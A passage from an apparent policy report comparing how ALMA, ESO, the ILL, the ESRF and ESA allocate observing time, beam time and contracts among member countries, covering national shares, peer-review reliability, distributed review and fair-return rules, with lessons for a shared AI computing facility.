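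Unused time is a minor problem at ALMA because its projects are small compared with the partners' shares. The average high-priority project in Cycle 12 took about 20 hours on the main array, and even Chile's share is about 430 hours. In the example, A2 alone needs three fifths of A's share. Large AI training runs would be closer to A2 than to a typical ALMA project, so strict national shares of an AI facility could leave a lot of capacity idle unless members could lend it to one another.

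### How shares change the odds

ALMA's regions don't request time in proportion to their shares, so their applicants face different odds. The table gives hours on the main array for Cycle 12 and the success rates calculated from them. The last column comes from ALMA's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026).

| Region | Hours requested, Cycle 12 | High-priority hours awarded | Success rate by hours | Oversubscription, Cycle 12 | Oversubscription, Cycle 13 |
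|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 2,454 | 462 | 18.8% | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| East Asia | 6,094 | 910 | 14.9% | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| North America | 9,510 | 1,378 | 14.5% | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Europe | 11,248 | 1,363 | 12.1% | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Outside the partnership | 757 | 45 | 5.9% | – | – |

An hour requested by applicants in Chile was about one and a half times as likely to succeed as an hour requested by applicants in Europe. The gap was smaller by number of proposals, with 15 percent of Chilean proposals succeeding and 12 percent of European ones. The gap should widen in Cycle 13 because European requests rose by 31 percent while Chilean requests fell.

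If every region had won time in proportion to what it requested in Cycle 12, Europe would have received about 190 more hours, enough for ten average European projects, and Chile about 120 fewer. About 6 percent of the high-priority time would have gone to a different region. This probably understates the effect of the shares, because it assumes that reviewers rate proposals from every region equally highly, which they do not.

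The Cycle 13 ratios allow a rough estimate of the rank at which each region's ALMA time will run out. If each region fills its share in rank order, the time will cover about the top 19 percent of the hours Chile requested and the top 10 percent of those Europe requested. ALMA's Cycle 12 report does not give the ranks at which time ran out in that cycle.

### Regional patterns in ALMA's rankings

European and North American proposals have ranked better than Chilean and East Asian ones since ALMA began. Carpenter (2019), in *Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Rankings*, found this pattern in the first seven cycles, when panels of experts reviewed the proposals. It was already present in the reviewers' individual scores, and the panel meetings changed it little. Carpenter suggested that language or communication style might be the cause, because most applicants in the lower-ranked regions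 are not native English speakers, but called any explanation speculative.

Shares affected the review itself in those years. ALMA chose panel members roughly in proportion to the regional shares. Before the panels met, staff dropped the proposals with the poorest preliminary scores, usually about 30 percent. They adjusted the cut so that the remaining proposals from each region added up to at least twice the hours available to it. Chile had the least competition, so a Chilean proposal could reach the discussion with a score that would have eliminated a European one.

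ALMA hid applicants' identities from reviewers in 2021, which tested whether prejudice against certain institutions explained the pattern. Carpenter, Corvillón and colleagues (2022), in *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process*, found that East Asian proposals still ranked below average. Simple favouritism towards one's own region doesn't fit well either, because East Asian reviewers also ranked East Asian proposals below average, though this was detectable only in the study of interstellar gas and star formation. In the other fields combined, East Asian reviewers were neutral towards proposals from their own region, while Europeans and North Americans still marked them down. Carpenter's suggestion is still consistent with these results, because anonymity does not hide unfamiliar English or a different way of making an argument.

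*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026), the largest study so far, covers more than 20,000 proposals from 2011 to 2025. The regions rank in broadly the same order under panels and distributed review, but East Asian proposals have improved by an amount that chance would produce less than once in ten thousand times. The improvement first appeared in 2022 and has grown since. Hatsukade (2026), in *Current Metrics of EA Proposals*, also reports a shrinking gap between East Asia and Europe.

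Carpenter and Corvillón cannot say what caused the change, because ALMA introduced anonymity and distributed review at almost the same time, while scientific priorities were also shifting. The mix of reviewers changed too. ALMA no longer balances reviewers by region, and only 3 to 6 percent of them are now Chilean. ALMA's partners have accepted review without regional quotas, though they still divide telescope time by quota.

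### Whether the shares are worth their cost

The main argument for shares is that they keep partners paying. A ministry that funds a quarter of an observatory has to justify the cost at home, which is hard to do if its scientists have only a chance of winning time. The argument is strongest for partners whose proposals tend to rank low, since they would lose the most under open competition. Applicants from outside the ALMA partnership also tend to rank below average but have no regional share, and in Cycle 12 they won high-priority time for only 2 of their 65 proposals, compared with 21 of 141 for Chile.

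The United Kingdom left Gemini despite having a guaranteed share of telescope time, which shows that such a share is not enough to hold a partnership together. Shares do make a partnership easier to rearrange, because a country can pay more or less and receive more or fewer hours accordingly.

Canada's experience at ALMA suggests that some partners can manage without a strict quota. According to CASCA's *ALMA Matters*, Canada has a nominal stake of 7.125 percent in North America's share. Canadian-led projects won 1.8 percent of North America's high-priority time in Cycle 11 and 13.9 percent in Cycle 12. Their average over all cycles is 6.9 percent, close to the stake. A patient partner with a strong research community can accept such swings, but a government sharing an AI facility might not wait for its average to return to its stake.

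The case against shares is that they put weaker proposals ahead of stronger ones. At ALMA, the damage is probably modest. About one proposal in eight wins high-priority time. If most telescope proposals are good or very good, as De Becker estimates, a European project that narrowly misses out usually loses to another good one. The damage would be much greater in a field where a few requests were far better than the rest, or where one partner had almost no competitive groups.

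How much science the quotas sacrifice also depends on why some regions' proposals rank lower. Quotas return time to people who deserved it if reviewers mark down good science because of how its authors write, but they reduce what astronomers discover with the telescope if the lower ranks reflect real differences in quality. ALMA's data do not show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

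East Asian scientists are guaranteed a share of ALMA's observing time, but they also want a fair chance to lead its largest projects. Milam reports that they make up only about 16 percent of the leaders and co-leaders of Large Programs, and that ALMA has approved no Large Program led from East Asia since Cycle 8. Users in the region also lack confidence in the reviews, citing poor comments and inconsistent rankings.

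## The European Southern Observatory: tests of whether reviewers agree

Webb, ALMA and Gemini all start by having experts rank proposals, however they then handle partner shares. A ranking is a good basis for awarding time only if another group of competent experts would have ranked the proposals in much the same way. The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs the Very Large Telescope in Chile, has tested for this agreement using years of its referees' grades.

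### How ESO allocates its time

ESO's Observing Programmes Committee ranks proposals on scientific merit and advises the Director General on who should get observing time. According to ESO's *OPC and Panels*, six people did this work in 1969. There are now 13 expert panels of six people, and the panel chairs sit on the committee.

Under ESO's *Step by step guidelines for the review*, panel members first grade proposals alone, from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). The panel then drops the lowest-ranked requests, except any that a member asks to keep, discusses the rest online, and grades them again. ESO puts the panels' average grades on a common scale and makes one ranked list for each telescope. The largest projects also need a qualified majority in the full committee.

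ESO says it awards time purely on merit, but Chile, as host, has a 10 percent share. ESO's *Fast Track Channel (FTC)* specifies that this share applies to the year's total time, not to each call. Applicants come from about 50 countries, far more than are members, and ESO has separate rules for proposals from non-member states. Australia is not a member, but a ten-year partnership signed in 2017 gives its astronomers access to ESO's own telescopes.

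In 2024 ESO was handling about 1,800 proposals a year, and about a quarter won time. It has since replaced its two calls a year with one. It received 1,285 proposals for the first yearly call, covering May 2026 to April 2027 (ESO 2025). A fast-track call in June 2026, for new ideas that could not wait for the next yearly call, brought in 244 more. The number of proposals has fallen, but astronomers ask for more time in each. They submitted only 40 percent more proposals to the yearly call than to a half-yearly one, but requested roughly twice the hours. Fast-track applicants requested 4.3 times the hours available, a ratio ESO (2026) calls comparable to that of the yearly call, so ESO can still grant a little under a quarter of the hours requested.

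Like ALMA, ESO uses distributed peer review, but only for smaller requests for telescope time. ESO used it for half of the proposals in its last half-yearly round (ESO 2025). In the first yearly round the proportion rose to 70 percent, but these proposals asked for only 24 percent of the hours, so expert panels still review the requests for most of the telescope time.

### How often two referees agree

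Patat (2018), in *Peer-review under review*, analysed 14,891 ESO proposals from 2008 to 2016. The 527 referees had given them more than 142,000 grades before meeting to discuss them. Referees on the same panel had read the same proposals, typically about 70, so Patat could check how often they put the same ones in their top quarter.

| Who is compared | Overlap of their top quarters | How Patat obtained it |
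|---|---|---|
| Two referees grading at random | 25% | arithmetic |
| Two real referees | 34% | measured |
| Two panels of three | 43% | by splitting real panels in half |
| Two panels of six | 55% | simulated |
| Two panels of twenty | 70% | simulated |

Two individual referees agreed on the top quarter only slightly more often than chance. When one referee placed a proposal in the top quarter, another placed it in the bottom quarter about one time in six. In the two middle quarters, individual referees agreed 26 to 27 percent of the time, almost exactly what random grading would give.

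Patat found little support for the common belief among astronomers that everyone can spot the very best proposals. When two half-panels, with three reviewers each, picked their top tenth of proposals, only 22 percent of their choices matched, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance.

To estimate the agreement between full panels, Patat used a simple model. Every proposal has a true grade, defined as the average that a very large number of referees would give it, and each referee reports that grade plus a random error. The important quantity is the ratio of the spread of the errors to the spread of the true grades:

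α = (spread of errors) / (spread of true grades)

The ESO data fit best with α = 1.7, so a single referee's error is usually larger than the difference in quality the referee is trying to detect. Averaging the grades of n referees divides the error by the square root of n. For a panel of six, the ratio of error to quality difference falls to 1.7/√6, or about 0.7, which is much better but still large.

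Patat concedes that the idea of a true grade is debatable, since a proposal's value depends on what else is known at the time. But the model, fitted only to data from astronomers, predicted one result from outside astronomy almost exactly. The organisers of NIPS, a machine-learning conference, gave 166 papers to two separate committees, and one committee rejected 57 percent of the papers the other accepted.

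### What disagreement means near the cut-off

ESO accepts roughly a quarter of its proposals, so the proposals ranked in the top quarter are roughly the ones that win time. If panels of six reviewers decided on their first grades alone, a different panel would have rejected about 45 of every 100 winners. It would have ranked 27 of them in the second quarter, 13 in the third and 4 in the bottom quarter.

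The simplest version of Patat's model, with bell curves for both quality and error, also gives the odds for individual proposals. A proposal that is truly better than 90 percent of its rivals would make a six-person panel's top quarter about three times in four. One that is better than 75 percent, exactly at the cutoff, would succeed about two times in five. One that is better than 60 percent should be rejected but would get in about one time in five. A rejection near the cutoff is therefore weak evidence of a proposal's quality, and resubmitting the same text is sensible.

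Patat's study stops before panels discuss proposals and take their final vote. Carpenter and Corvillón used ALMA's records to measure how discussion affects agreement within a panel. They took pairs of proposals that the same two reviewers had read and counted how often both reviewers preferred the same one. The reviewers agreed 56 to 57 percent of the time before discussion and 63 to 71 percent afterwards, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The pre-discussion rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between two reviewers' opinions, very close to the 0.22 that Patat measured at ESO.

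It is hard to know how much of the increase in agreement after discussion is real improvement. Discussion corrects misreadings, but it also lets a forceful member win over the others, and both raise agreement within the panel. Only a second panel, discussing the same proposals separately, could show whether discussion makes the result more repeatable.

### Distributed peer review, step by step

Larger panels might give a more reliable average, but panels of twenty referees would be hard to recruit and expensive to convene. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, proposed having applicants assess one another's applications. As a member of ESO's committee, Merrifield had been sent 113 applications to assess.

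Under ESO's current version, described in its *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)*, a lead scientist who submits a proposal agrees to review up to ten others or names a teammate who will. Someone who submits two proposals must review twenty. ESO waits until after the deadline to decide which proposals go to distributed review, so applicants can't trim a request to get the reviewers they prefer.

Software then matches proposals to reviewers by keyword, excludes obvious conflicts such as shared institutions, and by design includes some non-experts. Reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement and have four to five weeks to grade each proposal and write comments. ESO combines up to ten grades per proposal and rejects anything with a final grade worse than 3.0. Applicants receive all the comments unedited and learn which quarter of the ranking they finished in. If a reviewer misses the deadline, ESO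 automatically rejects that reviewer's own proposal. In the 2026 fast-track call, every reviewer met the deadline.

Reviewers in this system compete with the people they judge, so they have a reason to mark good proposals down. The main protection is the number of proposals. ALMA had 1,595 in distributed review in 2025, so each reviewer's set of ten was less than 1 percent of the competition, and marking down a strong rival would rarely free up the hours the reviewer needs. ALMA also asks for ranks from 1 to 10 instead of grades, so a reviewer who moves one proposal down must move another up. ESO uses grades, which let a reviewer mark all ten proposals harshly. It limits the harm by giving reviewers sets that overlap as little as possible, so that two harsh reviewers don't affect the same group of proposals.

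ALMA drops each proposal's worst rank, but this gives little protection against a hostile reviewer when the other reviewers are divided. Suppose ten reviewers rank a proposal 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. ALMA drops the 9, and the average is 4.6. If a hostile reviewer changes one of the 5s to a 10, ALMA drops the 10 instead, but the 9 now counts and the average worsens to 5.0. Without the rule, the average would have gone from 5.0 to 5.5, which is only a slightly larger change. The rule works well when everyone else likes the proposal, because the hostile rank is then the only bad one, but such proposals are uncommon. Carpenter and Corvillón found that the best and worst ranks were at least seven places apart for 77 percent of proposals.

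Carpenter and colleagues describe a stronger deterrent that Merrifield and Saari had suggested, in which a reviewer's own proposal would move up or down the final list depending on how closely the reviewer's ranking matched the consensus. That would punish sabotage, but it would also reward reviewers for guessing what others will think, which would hurt unusual ideas. ESO's published rules don't include this adjustment.

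Applicants who are friends can also favour each other's proposals. Computer scientists, who have used distributed review for conference papers for decades, use the term "collusion ring" for a group whose members try to get assigned one another's papers and then praise them. Letting applicants choose their own keywords would make this easier. ALMA now infers expertise from a person's current and past proposals, which is harder to manipulate, and ESO's mixture of experts and non-experts makes assignments less predictable. Neither observatory can stop two friends from telling each other which anonymous proposal is theirs.

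These protections depend on having hundreds of applicants. At an AI facility with eight companies asking for most of the chips, every company would review all its rivals, and two of them could easily make a deal.

### Trials at Gemini, ESO and ALMA

Gemini tried distributed review in 2014 on Canadian-led proposals that its regular committee was also judging. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (Mason and colleagues, 2014) reports some correlation between the two rankings, and agreement about the weakest proposals. However, participation was voluntary and the committee's top-ranked proposals were not included, so the trial could not show whether applicants would also have ranked them highly. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf and colleagues, 2020) describes ESO's own trial, which ran alongside its regular committee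 for the observing period that began in April 2019. ESO based its present system on that trial and on ALMA's experience.

ALMA's change was much larger. Its last full panel review, in 2019, needed 158 reviewers in 25 panels, and each typically read about 100 proposals. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that ALMA first tested distributed review on 249 proposals in an extra call, and that most participants then supported it for smaller requests. ALMA switched in 2021, and about 1,100 people now write some 16,000 reviews a year.

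Carpenter and Corvillón tested whether applicants disagree with one another more than panel members did. They used the panels' old scores to simulate how panel members would have ranked sets of ten proposals, because the two systems worked differently. The typical spread of ranks around a proposal's average was 2.63 places for applicants under distributed review, 2.59 for panel members before discussion, and 2.40 for panel members after discussion. Applicants were thus about as consistent as panel members who had not yet discussed the proposals.

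Reviewers still disagreed widely. About 26 percent of proposals received the best possible rank from one reviewer and the worst from another. Even in a simulation using scores from after panel discussion, the figure was 17 percent. The range of topics among the top-ranked proposals did not change. They covered an average of 87 percent of ALMA's subject keywords under both systems.

These comparisons show that the two systems behave alike overall, but not that they would choose the same proposals. Testing that requires both systems to judge the same applications. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, did this with grant proposals and found only some overlap in the results, according to Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (2025). Given Patat's figures, two ordinary panels would also have overlapped only partly.

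### What users dislike

The astronomer Meredith MacGregor told Physics Today in 2024, "I have yet to meet someone who says distributed peer review is great." Users complain that nobody discusses their proposals, that students may be among the reviewers, and that reviewers may know little about the subject or be competing for time on the same instrument.

The observatories have good evidence on how well students review. Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues (2025) report that ESO applicants rated 9 percent of students' comments as not useful, compared with 14 percent of those from professional astronomers beyond the postdoctoral stage. At ALMA, 228 reviewers rated a random sample of other reviewers' comments without seeing the accompanying ranks. They judged 54 percent to be of high quality, 36 percent adequate and 10 percent low, and the seniority of the person who wrote the comment made little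 difference. At that rate, an applicant who receives ten reviews should expect about one of low quality.

Discussion has proved harder to replace. ALMA gives reviewers a second stage in which they can read one another's comments and change their rankings, but they change only 6.5 percent of ranks. Milam reports that 62 percent of reviewers completed this stage in 2025. When panels met, 34 percent of the proposals that ended in the top tenth had been lifted there by the second stage. Since panels stopped meeting, the figure has been 7 percent. ALMA's scientific advisers suggested making the stage compulsory, which would ensure that reviewers open the comments but couldn't make them reconsider their rankings.

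ESO answers fears of plagiarism by pointing out that a panel member sees about 80 proposals, while a distributed reviewer sees no more than ten. But each proposal now goes to ten readers instead of six, and all ten have projects of their own in the same competition. ESO says it knows of very few cases of theft. Its *Call for Proposals for Period 118* (2026) also addresses a newer risk, forbidding any use of AI to evaluate proposals as a breach of confidentiality.

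### Drawing lots for the middle

If reviewers cannot reliably rank the proposals in the middle of the list, a facility could hold a partial lottery, drawing lots only for those proposals, as Alison Hatt recommends. No facility was doing so in September 2024, and in 2026 Webb, ALMA and ESO were all still using ranked lists.

A lottery sacrifices more quality when the middle group is wider, because a panel's average contains some information even about proposals in that group. Suppose 100 proposals compete for 25 places, and quality and error follow bell curves as before. If the facility accepts the top 15, rejects the bottom 65 and draws 10 of the remaining 20 by lot, it keeps about 95 percent of the gain in quality that a strict ranking offers over choosing all 25 at random. If it accepts only the top 10 and draws 15 from the next 50, it keeps about 75 percent.

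A narrow lottery takes little effort to run. Reviewers can skip the hardest comparisons, and any prejudices they have cannot affect the draw. Patat cites the philosopher Donald Gillies, who argues for random selection because peer review favours mainstream research. But the middle group still has cut-offs, and reviewers will disagree about which proposals fall just outside them. A lottery would also reward people for submitting more proposals, since each one good enough for the middle group adds another chance of winning. Facilities would probably have to limit submissions per team.

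Even without a lottery, proposals are rarely chosen on merit alone, because practical considerations settle many close cases. ESO tells reviewers that a target's position in the sky, the need for dark nights and the demand for the telescope can all be critical to whether a proposal runs. It also asks panels to give special consideration to projects that need more time to finish. These are sensible reasons, and using them isn't usually seen as overruling the experts.

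A government could use the same freedom by asking a facility to prefer, among proposals of similar grade, those that serve a national priority or come from a favoured company. The experts' ranking would look intact, and the loss of quality might be small. This steering would also be very hard to detect from the results. In Patat's simulations, the top quarters chosen by two honest panels usually overlapped by 38 to 72 percent, so changing a few places in every hundred would look like ordinary disagreement. A public draw among similarly graded proposals would remove that freedom. Without a draw, a facility could publish its tie-breaking rules before the call and record each case in which they changed the order.

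## Neutron sources, X-ray sources and the European Space Agency: fair return rules

Two research institutes in Grenoble, France, openly use nationality to settle close cases when allocating experiment time. The Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL) operates a reactor that supplies neutrons for experiments, and the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) produces very bright X-rays. At both, experts rank the proposals, and the institute then adjusts the result so that each paying country gets roughly the time it paid for. This is one form of fair return (in French, *juste retour*).

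Under the other form of fair return, a country that pays a tenth of the budget expects its companies to win about a tenth of the contracts. The European Space Agency (ESA) built its industrial policy on this idea, and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, considers it when purchasing. EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers for Europe, divides computing time in proportion to financial contributions.

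### Contracts in proportion to contributions

ESA keeps score with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = (country's share of contracts) / (country's share of contributions)

ESA's founding convention sets an ideal coefficient of 1. Member states set a minimum and can revise it at regular reviews, but never below 0.8. The convention also weights contracts by their technological interest, so a routine order counts for less than an advanced one at the same price. If a country seems likely to miss the minimum at the next review, the director general proposes corrections within the normal purchasing rules. If the shortfall persists after the review, correcting it takes precedence over those rules.

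Germany contributes 23 percent of ESA's budget, according to the agency's director general, Josef Aschbacher, in *Results of the ESA Ministerial Council Meeting 2025*. If ESA placed contracts worth 10 billion euros, German companies would need 2.3 billion for a coefficient of 1 and 1.84 billion for 0.8. A country that contributes 1 percent would need 100 million for a coefficient of 1 and 80 million for 0.8. A 30 million euro contract would raise the small country's coefficient by 0.3 and Germany's by about 0.01, so winning or losing one contract can move a small member between surplus and shortfall. This is a good reason to add up contracts over several years, as the convention does.

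Both sets of shares add up to 100 percent, so one country can get more than its share only if others get less. A minimum of 0.8 for everyone therefore reserves 80 percent of the contract value, country by country, before any company bids. Companies from different countries compete freely only for the other 20 percent, which a minimum of 0.95 would reduce to 5 percent.

Critics think the fair return rule makes European space projects more expensive and European companies weaker. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, written for the European Commission, recommended phasing the rule out. It argued that the rule scatters supply chains across countries, duplicates capacity and steers work away from the most competitive firms. The extra cost is hard to measure because it is the gap between the winning bid and the best bid from any country, and foreign companies that know the work is going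 elsewhere have little reason to prepare a serious bid.

Aschbacher has defended the policy against calls to abolish it, saying that member states strongly support it as "a very fundamental rule" (European Spaceflight, *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as "Fundamental"*). Governments are still willing to pay, and in Bremen in November 2025 they approved 22.3 billion euros, the largest contributions in the agency's history (ESA, 2025). That is only weak evidence for the rule, because governments had other reasons to spend more. Aschbacher himself sees the record as a sign that Europe wants autonomy in space.

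Aschbacher defended the policy alongside plans to change how it works. ESA's European Launcher Challenge, a programme to support new rocket companies, shows one way to do this. ESA shortlisted five companies in July 2025, and governments then decided in Bremen how much funding to give them. Governments still mostly fund their own industry, but only shortlisted companies can receive the money.

The European Union may reduce the rule's importance even if ESA doesn't change it, because EU space programmes follow EU procurement law, which has no national return rule. If a larger share of European space money passes through the EU, the return coefficient will govern less of it. At its October 2026 meeting, ESA's Council discussed the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034 and asked for a clear division of responsibilities between the two bodies (ESA (2026)).

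Under the ESRF's looser rule for contracts, any member can ask the governing council to consider measures when contracts and contributions diverge significantly. The results have been very uneven. NordForsk, which funds research cooperation among the Nordic countries, reports that in the early years the coefficients, excluding civil engineering, were between 1.1 and 1.3 for France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but 0.3 for Spain.

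The United Kingdom has since lost its advantage. *Impact evaluation of ESRF* (Brown, Seth and colleagues, 2023) found that British suppliers won 6 percent of the contracts between 2015 and 2021, worth nearly 16 million euros, while the country contributed about 10.5 percent of the budget. That is a return coefficient of 0.57. To reach 1, British suppliers would have needed about 12 million euros more in contracts over the seven years. That is small compared with a contribution of about 9.5 million euros a year, so a British minister unhappy with the ESRF would do better to examine beam time than contracts.

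### The ILL: adjusting 5 to 10 percent of the time

The ILL's main owners, called Associates, are research organisations from France, Germany and the United Kingdom. According to the ILL's annual report, the Associates paid 70.9 million euros of its 104 million budget in 2025, and ten other countries, called Scientific Members, paid 24.8 million. More than half of the budget went on staff, so the members' main return is time on the instruments.

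Expert panels meet twice a year. Under ILL's *Subcommittee Chairperson Terms of reference* (2026), their members grade each proposal from 1 to 10. Proposals above 7 are A proposals and get time, while those at 4 or below are C proposals and do not. Those in between are B proposals, which the panel ranks separately for each instrument and accepts in order until the time runs out. A proposals should take no more than about 70 percent of the allocated time. If an instrument has spare time, the panel chairs can bid for it on behalf of proposals that missed out, and the director of the science division decides.

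The ILL's management makes the national adjustment after the scientific review. ILL's *Your standard proposal* states that the adjustment usually affects 5 to 10 percent of the allocated beam time. For 2025, the ILL allocated 2,718 of the 5,454 days requested. At that rate, the adjustment would have affected 136 to 272 days, or roughly 37 to 74 of the year's 735 experiments.

Since B proposals receive at least about 30 percent of the time, management could make the whole adjustment among them and leave the A proposals alone. At most a third of the time in the B band would then move between countries. The effect on an individual applicant also depends on the instrument. In 2025, applicants requested 27 days on PorTo, a new imaging instrument, and received all 27. On the spectrometer IN22, applicants requested 92 days of the ILL's time and received 18. Moving a day from one country to another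 therefore displaces someone on IN22 but not on PorTo.

The ILL also limits its ordinary competition to proposals in which at least two thirds of the proposers work at institutions in member countries. ILL scientists do not count, so a team can't meet the threshold by adding its local contact. Proposals that fall below it still go to the panels, and the director can give an exceptional one discretionary time. An older page, ILL's *Proposal submission*, adds that the director may limit the number of proposals that include scientists from non-member countries.

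According to Neutrons Canada's *Institut Laue-Langevin*, Canada is expected to invest in the ILL and will receive beam time in proportion to its investment, but until then the ILL treats Canadian applicants like those from member countries. This lets Canadian scientists get into the habit of using the reactor, which should help when they ask their government for the money.

### The ESRF: merit first, then a correction

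Proposals for X-ray time at the ESRF rose from 792 in 1995 to 2,200 in 2024, according to *30 years of ESRF users* (2024). Thirteen expert panels grade the proposals from 0 to 5.5 and rank them, while facility staff check feasibility and safety. ESRF's *Proposal Review* lists country balance as an additional criterion, meant to ensure "a fair scientific return to the funding partners".

Ranking alone had left lasting gaps between the time countries paid for and the time they received. NordForsk reports that in the first decade Germany and Italy tended to receive less than they paid for, while the United Kingdom, Spain and the Nordic countries received more. In 2004 the ESRF's Council decided to allocate 80 percent of the time on scientific merit alone. For the other 20 percent, an algorithm combined the panels' scores with a preference for countries that had used too little time.

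A country that pays for 10 percent of the facility might win only 5 percent of the time on merit. If 80 of every 100 shifts are awarded on merit and 20 are held in reserve, it would win 4 of the 80 and need 6 of the 20 to reach its share. The reserve is large enough to do this for two or three such countries, but not for half the membership. ESA's minimum reverses these proportions by fixing at least 80 percent of the contracts by country.

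The ESRF concluded that its correction caused no significant loss of scientific quality, because peer review is too uncertain for small differences in grade to mean much. Patat's results from ESO support the claim of that uncertainty but not the full conclusion, because over hundreds of swaps the lower-ranked proposals will be somewhat weaker on average. The difference is probably small as long as the swaps stay close to the cut-off.

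The table compares what the four largest members pay with the time they used. The contribution shares come from a presentation by Daillant (2025) and match those ESRF (2024) published for January 2024. The beam time shares come from Brown and colleagues.

| Country | Share of contributions, 2025 | Share of beam time, 2011–2021 | Time divided by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 27.5% | 24% | 0.87 |
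| Germany | 24.0% | 25% | 1.04 |
| Italy | 13.2% | 12% | 0.91 |
| United Kingdom | 10.5% | 9% | 0.86 |

The ratios are rough because the two columns cover different years. They also look slightly too low, because the full members' shares add up to 100 percent, while associate countries such as Austria and Israel pay roughly another 6 percent and also use time. A full member that got exactly what it paid for would therefore have a ratio of about 0.94. Germany was above that level, France and the United Kingdom were a little below it, and no country was far from it. Germany had used less than its share before the 2004 correction, so its later ratio is what one would expect if the correction worked, although German scientists may simply have written more and better proposals.

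### Paying for more than one's share

The Council also agreed in 2004 that a country should pay extra if it used substantially more time than its share. The threshold was an eighth above the share, so the Nordic countries, which then contributed 4 percent as a single member, could use up to 4.5 percent without a surcharge. They have paid for overuse since 2005.

Their bill for 2011 included a regular contribution of 3.47 million euros and a surcharge of 0.54 million for overuse in 2009. Nordic groups had used 5.9 percent of the shifts that year, almost 50 percent more than their share, but the surcharge raised their bill by only 16 percent. If the ESRF counted shifts for billing the way NordForsk does, each extra shift their scientists won cost about a third as much as a shift within the share.

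The Spanish government chose not to pay the surcharge, so the ESRF limited Spain's use to 4 percent, the same as its contribution. Spanish scientists therefore received less time than the panels would have given them. At an AI facility, a similar surcharge would let a rich member use more than its share of computing whenever its proposals ranked well. Rival governments would probably object to this much more strongly than anyone objected to extra Nordic X-ray experiments.

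Overuse became more contentious when budgets shrank. For 2011 to 2013 the Council limited members that had cut their contributions to a fixed share of the time, 10.32 percent for the United Kingdom and 13.41 percent for Italy. The Nordic delegation then warned that it would not automatically pay if the new procedure pushed Nordic use above 6 percent. Its objection was reasonable, because time denied to British and Italian teams goes to other members, who could then be billed for it.

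In NordForsk's interviews, scientists accepted the preference for underusers as fair but disliked the caps. They feared that teams from a capped country would become less attractive as partners, however good their science. Both measures move time from one country to another, but a preference spreads the loss thinly over everyone else, while a cap concentrates it on scientists whose country has used up its allowance.

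### Counting experiments with several countries

ALMA mostly counts a joint project against the lead scientist's region, but the ESRF figures that NordForsk uses divide shifts among countries in proportion to how many proposers work in each. An 18-shift experiment with four proposers in Sweden and two in Denmark would count as 12 Swedish shifts and 6 Danish ones.

The Nordic countries also have to divide their joint contribution among themselves, and for this they count institutions instead of people. Their 2007 agreement works as follows:

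1. For each experiment, count the participating institutions in ESRF member and associate countries. The ESRF itself counts as one if it takes part.
2. Divide the number from one country by that total to get the country's fraction.
3. Multiply the fraction by the number of shifts, and by a weight of 1 for standard experiments, 0.25 for experiments on beamlines that outside research groups run, and 0 for industrial ones.
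4. Add up the results for each country and divide by the Nordic total.

If the same 18 shifts involved two Danish universities, one Swedish, one German and one American, the American university would not count, because the United States is not a member. Denmark's fraction would be two quarters, or 9 shifts, and Sweden's would be one quarter, or 4.5. If the two Danish groups belonged to one university at the same address, each member country's fraction would be a third, or 6 shifts, and Denmark would have a smaller share of the bill for the same experiment.

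These calculations set the contributions for three years at a time, based on earlier use. Norway had paid 14 percent of the Nordic contribution under the original fixed shares. Its share rose to 25.6 percent for 2008 to 2010, then fell to 18.6 percent for 2011 to 2013. At the 2011 level of contributions, that fall saved Norway about 243,000 euros a year. The method reverses fair return by making payment depend on use. It seems fairer, because no panel has to favour anyone, but a ministry can't know what it will owe until its scientists have finished their experiments. Members also pay more when their applicants succeed, which might lead a poor member to discourage its scientists from applying.

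### What a member can expect for its money

Balancing makes the return predictable enough for a ministry to defend its budget, but does not guarantee it. Brown and colleagues stress that British use of the ESRF depends on the quality of the proposals and on the competition. A government that wants more certainty can pay for its own equipment. Outside groups built and operate 13 of the ESRF's 44 beamlines, and they can give their own members priority as long as they leave a third of the time to the ESRF's peer review. The United Kingdom spends about 1.7 million euros a year on one of these, called XMaS, in addition to its contribution to the ESRF.

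A fixed share also doesn't protect a member when the facility shrinks. In December 2025 the ESRF told its users that its Council had ordered it to cut annual running costs by 5 million euros. ESRF's *Important Update* (2025) explains that the facility asked its scientific advisers to choose which instruments would lose time. They recommended suspending two beamlines and halving the time on two more. Every member's percentage stayed the same, but a country whose scientists relied on those four beamlines lost more than the others. The percentages don't reflect that difference because they treat all shifts as equal.

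Members also have to agree on what counts as a return. Between 2011 and 2021, the United Kingdom used 9 percent of the ESRF's beam time, and British authors appeared on 17 percent of the resulting publications. Before the shutdown that began in 2018, the country supplied about 10 percent of the individual users. British suppliers won 6 percent of the contracts. A British official could compare these figures with the country's 10.5 percent contribution and show that it does very well out of the ESRF or rather badly, depending on which figure they chose.

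The publication figure can't show that the United Kingdom has done better than other countries at supporting high-quality research, although Brown and colleagues take it as a sign that it has. The figure includes every paper with at least one British author, and in 2021, 92 percent of those papers also had authors from abroad. France and Germany could count many of the same papers, so the national shares add up to far more than 100 percent. Beam time is a better basis for settling accounts because all users' shares add up to 100 percent, even if members must still argue about how to split a joint experiment.

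Those arguments end up in the Council. According to NordForsk, changing the policy for sharing time requires the support of members holding two thirds of the capital, and no more than half of the members may vote against it. At current shares, France and Germany together hold 51.5 percent, so they cannot change the policy alone. France and the United Kingdom together hold 38 percent, enough to block a change that would reduce their time.

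## CERN: experiments, pledged computing and the end of cooperation with Russia

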